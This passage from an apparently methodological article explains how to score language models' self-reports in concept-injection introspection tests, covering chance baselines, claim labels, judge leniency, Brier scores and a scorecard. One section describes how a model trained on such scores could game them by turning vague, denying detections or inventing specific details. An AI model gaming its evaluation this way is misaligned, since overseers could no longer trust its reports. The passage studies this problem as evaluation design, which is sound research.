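Suppose the 40 hits include four for each concept. She can shuffle the planted concepts among these trials and score the same names again. Since every name is on the list of ten, each has a one-in-ten chance of matching, so she should expect four correct names by luck. Twelve is well above that. The share of the possible improvement over luck is

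(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 22%.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a similar control with 150 concepts. When they scored the thoughts Gemma named against unrelated concepts, none matched. Chance matches are rare with 150 concepts but can make up a third of the apparent successes with ten.

Comparing against a shuffled list does not control for steering. A vector that makes the model likely to write "volcano" will produce more matches than the shuffled list, even if the model has not recognised anything. To measure this effect, the evaluator can apply the same vectors and ask the model for the first word that comes to mind, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did.

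The average can also hide a difference between names. Suppose the model named "apple" on 25 of its 40 hits.

| Name given | Times given | Right | Expected by luck | Right when given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 25 | 4 | 2.5 | 16% |
| Any other concept | 15 | 8 | 1.5 | 53% |

The model names "apple" every time it detects an apple vector, so a table of successes by concept would show "apple" as its best result, even though it is the model's least trustworthy answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead published a table of every planted concept against every answer. Such a table would show whether the model gives the same answer for many different concepts, and it is worth publishing whenever the list of concepts is short enough.

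### A label for each claim

Nobody has published a standard procedure for scoring a mixed report claim by claim, but an evaluator could build one from existing measures. She would first split each report into claims, as Lek and colleagues do with decoded activations. She would then compare how often each claim appears when the state it describes is present, when a different state is present, and when nothing has been planted. Based on the results, she would give each claim one of five labels, which combine Atkinson and colleagues' distinction between accurate and causal claims with a label for untested claims.

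| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and right | The claim depends on the state and is true | "It is about a volcano", with a volcano vector |
| Grounded but wrong | The claim depends on the state but is false | "I see a pizza", with a pizza vector and a grey image |
| True without dependence | The claim is true but equally common without the state | "I am a transformer-based language model" |
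| False | The claim is false and does not depend on the state | "It is about an apple", with a volcano vector |
| Untested | Nobody has made the comparison, or no comparison is known | "It feels calm and spacious" |

Even a claim of detection can be grounded but wrong. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put a poetic text about salience and attention in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a 47% probability without an injection and a lower probability with one. In Llama-3.3-70B, a document on introspection reduced balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Both models' answers depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction. An evaluator who knew this could detect injections by reversing the answers, which wouldn't work if a model always gave the same answer.

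A single trial rarely settles which label a claim deserves. When the planted concept is "apple" and the model names it, the name could depend on the vector or be the model's usual guess. The evaluator can estimate how many of the correct names depend on the vector with

share = 1 − r₀/r₁,

where r₁ is how often the model gives the name when that concept is present and r₀ is how often it gives the name when another concept is present. This assumes that the vector never stops the model from giving a name it would otherwise have guessed.

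Among the invented model's detections, r₁ for "apple" is 4 out of 4, and r₀ is 21 out of 36, or 58%. The grounded share is about 42%, so more than half of the correct "apple" answers are probably true without dependence, meaning the model would have said "apple" anyway. This estimate is very rough because the model detected only four apple vectors. For the other nine concepts, r₁ averages 22% and r₀ about 2%, which gives a share of 90%, so their correct names are mostly grounded.

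Elaborations need their own comparison, separate from the one for the claim of detection. Suppose the evaluator used a weak vector on half of the injection trials and a strong one on the other half, and decided in advance that only the strong one would count as intense. The model called the thought "overly intense" in 11 of 15 detections of weak vectors (73%), 19 of 25 detections of strong ones (76%) and both false alarms. In this sample, the model usually used the phrase when it claimed a detection, and did so about equally often for weak and strong vectors. The evaluator therefore labels the phrase "true without dependence" on strong trials and "false" on weak ones. If she had compared only injection trials with sham trials, the phrase would have looked grounded, because it appeared on 30 of 100 injection trials and 2 of 100 sham trials.

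### Claims that nobody has tested

Many elaborations will remain untested, and there is no neutral way to include them in a percentage. Consider three possible reports about a planted volcano:

- Report A: "I detect an injected thought. It is about an apple."
- Report B: "I detect an injected thought. It feels distant. It has a soft edge."
- Report C: "I detect an injected thought. It is about a volcano. It feels restless."

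Suppose the detection claim is grounded in all three reports and "volcano" is grounded in report C. The evaluator can leave the untested claims out of the calculation or count them as false.

| Report | Score without untested claims | Score if untested claims count as false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| B | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| C | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

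Leaving out uncheckable claims gives reports B and C the same perfect score, even though B does not name the concept. B could add ten more sentences about how the thought feels and still score 100%. A model can also improve its score by replacing a claim that might be wrong with one that nobody can check.

Counting claims that can't yet be tested as false makes B look worse than A, although only A contains a known error. It also lowers C's score for a claim that might be true. If researchers later found a way to test "restless" and confirmed it, C's score would rise from 67% to 100% without any change in the model.

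The two scores are still useful together because they mark the lowest and highest values that B and C could get once the remaining claims are tested. A wide gap means that most of the report is still unverified. The evaluator should also separate claims she can describe an experiment for, such as "overly intense", from claims she can't, such as "calm and spacious".

Lek and colleagues define assertion risk as the share of claims in decoded text that the source contradicts or does not support. They leave out predictions about future text and claims about hidden computation, which their judge model marks as "not assessed". This rule is reasonable for checking descriptions of a source text, but self-reports consist mostly of claims about hidden computation, so an evaluator who copied the rule would exclude the claims she most wanted to test.

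They also measure how much of the text the bad claims take up, and an evaluator could adapt this measure to expose padding. For Anthropic's released Gemma-3-12B autoencoder, 83.1% of claims were contradicted or unsupported, and these claims covered 67.5% of the tokens. For an autoencoder they trained themselves for the same model, the figures were 77.8% and 44.2%. The shares of bad claims are similar, but those claims take up much less of the second autoencoder's text. For self-reports, the equivalent would be the share of words devoted to untested claims, which make up most of report B.

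Counting words also makes the score depend less on how a judge splits the report into claims. One judge might count "a vivid, intense, intrusive thought" as one claim and another might count three, which can change a percentage of claims considerably but should have little effect on a percentage of words.

### Errors by the judge

Most studies use another language model to grade the answers, and a lenient grader can count wrong answers as correct. Lederman and Mahowald found their grader sometimes too permissive about names, so for one experiment they searched for the exact word instead.

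Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared several grading methods with the labels of a person who judged 307 concept-answer pairs without knowing the methods' grades. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Grading method | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Exact word | 0.92 |
| Two language-model judges | 0.93 and 0.95 |
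| Closest concept by similarity of meaning | 0.65 |

The similarity method was the most lenient, but it did not change the result much. Gemma's joint score was 34.7% by similarity, 33.3% by one of the language-model judges and 31.3% by exact word. Leniency would matter more for a model whose answers were often near misses.

The evaluator can correct for some leniency by having the same judge score the shuffled names. A judge that accepts "fruit" for "apple" will do so in both sets, so the number of matches expected by luck will rise too. In the invented test, a judge that accepted 16 names before shuffling and eight after would give weaker evidence than one that accepted 12 and four, because 16 is only twice the number expected by luck, while 12 is three times that number.

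Small grading errors affect d′ most when false alarms are rare. If a judge misread one of the 98 sham denials as a claim of detection, the false-positive rate would rise to 3% and d′ would fall from 1.80 to 1.63, so it's worth having a person read every apparent false alarm. The judge should not be told which trials had an injection when it grades detection, but it needs the planted concept to grade whether the model named it correctly.

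Requiring quotations makes the judge's work easier to check. Lek and colleagues' judge must quote the source whenever it marks a claim as supported or contradicted. A second judge, which looks for writing defects, must quote the faulty words, and Lek and colleagues discard any defect whose quotation does not appear exactly in the text. A judge of self-reports could quote the words that make each claim and point to the matching entry in the experiment's log, such as the planted concept or strength. This would catch a judge that invents a claim, but not one that quotes the right words and misreads them.

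Quoting also can't fix a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing. In one OWMI test, models reflected freely, and a keyword search checked their reflections for signs of disturbed processing. The search flagged sham trials as often as intervention trials. Ferrara concludes that the search measured vocabulary and bases no claim on it.

### Answers that cannot be scored

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues count garbled or wrongly formatted answers as failures, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent answers. If 20 of the invented model's 100 injection trials had produced nonsense, its 40 detections would be 40% of all trials but 50% of the coherent ones.

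Leaving out unusable answers can distort the score when the intervention itself makes answers unusable. In the part of OWMI that tested several kinds of intervention, 14.4% of answers were unusable after an intervention, compared with 11.1% after a sham. In the larger set of 11,216 pairs, d′ was 0.0039 when Ferrara dropped unusable answers and −0.122 when he counted them as no evidence of a change. Because the sign depended on how he handled these answers, he treated neither value as a real effect.

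Counting unusable answers can also create a false success. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same answer in all ten scorable pairs. Including its many unusable answers raised d′ to 0.83, because they were not equally common in the two conditions. An evaluator should publish the scores with and without unusable answers, along with the number of unusable answers in each condition. If the two scores disagree, the test has not settled whether the model detects anything.

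### Scoring stated confidence

A model can make a weak claim less misleading by giving it low confidence. The *Brier score* measures how well stated confidence matches the results:

BS = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²,

where n is the number of claims, p is the confidence in a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table applies it to the invented model's 40 names, of which 12 are correct.

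| Confidence in the names | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% in every name | 0.57 |
| 30% in every name | 0.21 |
| 15% in "apple", 50% in any other name | 0.18 |

The model improves most by lowering its confidence to 30%, its actual success rate. This requires no information about any particular trial, so 0.21 is the baseline to beat. The last row scores slightly better because the model's confidence differs between its stock answer and the other names it gives.

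A good Brier score is evidence that a model's claims are accurate, but not that they are grounded. A model could score well because it learned in training that "apple" is a common wrong guess. It would also get a perfect score for stating with 100% confidence that it is a language model.

A poor score can also hide useful information. In a small trial run of OWMI, Qwen2.5-7B had a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Yet in the main test, where it gave the same answer every time, its confidence was lower after interventions than after shams. The Brier score penalises overconfidence even when the confidence ratings rank the trials usefully, so an evaluator should also calculate AUROC for the ratings.

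Confidence ratings are useful only when each claim has its own. In "I'm fairly sure I detect a thought about an apple," one rating covers both the detection, which is usually right, and the concept named, which is usually wrong. Ferrara also separates the confidence a model states from the probabilities it assigns to its next tokens, since the two can differ.

### What training on the score would teach

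If developers trained a model to improve one of these scores, it might learn to make fewer claims without learning anything about its own states. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right name, loses k points for a wrong one and gets nothing for a vague answer or silence. If its names are right with probability p, the average reward for naming a concept is

p − k(1 − p).

Naming a concept gains points on average only if the penalty for a wrong name, k, is less than p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the name is right. The hypothetical model is right 30% of the time overall, which puts the limit at 0.43, so a penalty of 1 point would teach it to stop naming concepts. With a penalty of 0.5, its stock answer, "apple", would lose an average of 0.26 points and the other names would gain 0.30. The model would learn to drop only "apple" if it could tell that answer from the others. Otherwise it would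 stop naming concepts altogether, because naming would lose an average of 0.05 points.

A model can also avoid the penalty by being vague. If it replaced 20 of its wrong "apple" answers with "something hard to describe", its count under Lederman and Mahowald's labels would change from 28 wrong names to 8 wrong names and 20 vague answers, even though it had learned nothing new about the planted concepts. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect in autoencoders, where rewarding accuracy throughout training made the text vaguer.

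Training can also change how willing a model is to report anything. Macar and colleagues trained several models on pairs of answers that favoured affirming thoughts and internal states over denying them, and true detections rose substantially. Training that favours denial could plausibly reduce them. A scoring rule that punished false alarms heavily and ignored missed detections would also favour denial. Zou and colleagues make this problem visible by reporting correct "none" answers separately from correct positions. A model that always answered "none" would get every sham trial right and every injection trial wrong.

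Lek and colleagues have a measure that would expose vague wording. They write a question that two closely related source texts answer differently, such as who lent a book to whom. A reader model then answers it for one text, using either the explanation of that text or the explanation of the other one. They calculate

log [p(right answer | matching explanation) / p(right answer | other explanation)].

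An explanation that mentions only that someone lent a book scores zero, because it fits both texts. For self-reports, the evaluator could plant "ocean" on some trials and "lake" on others, then ask a reader which word each report describes. A report of "something about water" would not help the reader choose. If the reader gave "ocean" a probability of 90% after an ocean report and 10% after a lake report, the score would be ln 9, or about 2.2.

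This measure can't replace a check for false claims. While Lek and colleagues' autoencoders were training, it rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, and the share of unsupported claims rose too. Most of the rise in the measure came from the wrong explanation misleading the reader more, and less of it from the right explanation helping more. Rewarding only this separation could therefore encourage specific but invented details.

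The best protection is to keep the scored test out of training and to use concepts, prompts and strengths the model has not seen. Accuracy after training would still need an interventional check, since Tang and colleagues found that training on correct reports can make reports more accurate without grounding them.

### A scorecard

A useful scorecard keeps these measures apart and gives the counts behind them. For the invented test, it might look like this.

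| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 sham trials; d′ = 1.80, roughly 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Name, given detection | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 40 expected by luck |
| "Apple" | Right 4 of 25 times | 2.5 expected by luck |
| Other names | Right 8 of 15 times | 1.5 expected by luck |
| Detection and right name | 12 of 100 | Not measured: naming under the same steering without a question about thoughts |
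| "Overly intense" | 76% of detections with strong vectors | 73% with weak vectors |
| Untested claims | Number, and share of words | Whether a test is known |
| Confidence in names | Brier score of 0.18 | 0.21 for always giving 30% |
| Unusable answers | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 sham trials |
| Judge | Kappa with blind human labels | Same judge on shuffled names |

The scorecard has no total because a total would require weighting detection, naming and elaboration, and a high score on one could hide a failure on another. When results are mixed, Ferrara recommends making only the weakest claim whose conditions the evidence fully meets. Here, the evaluator could conclude that the model's "yes" depends on injections and that the names it gives carry some information about the concept. She could not conclude that the model recognises the concept, because she has not measured how often steering alone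 produces the name. She would also need to ask the model unrelated questions to rule out a bias towards "yes".

The scorecard also helps her read a new report. If it claims a detection, names a volcano and calls the thought intense, she can give some weight to the detection and the name and ignore the intensity. How much weight the detection deserves depends on how common injections are. In the test, where half of the trials had one, a "yes" was right 40 times out of 42, or 95%. If only one conversation in 100 had an injection, the same model's "yes" would be right about 17% of the time, since

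(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.17.
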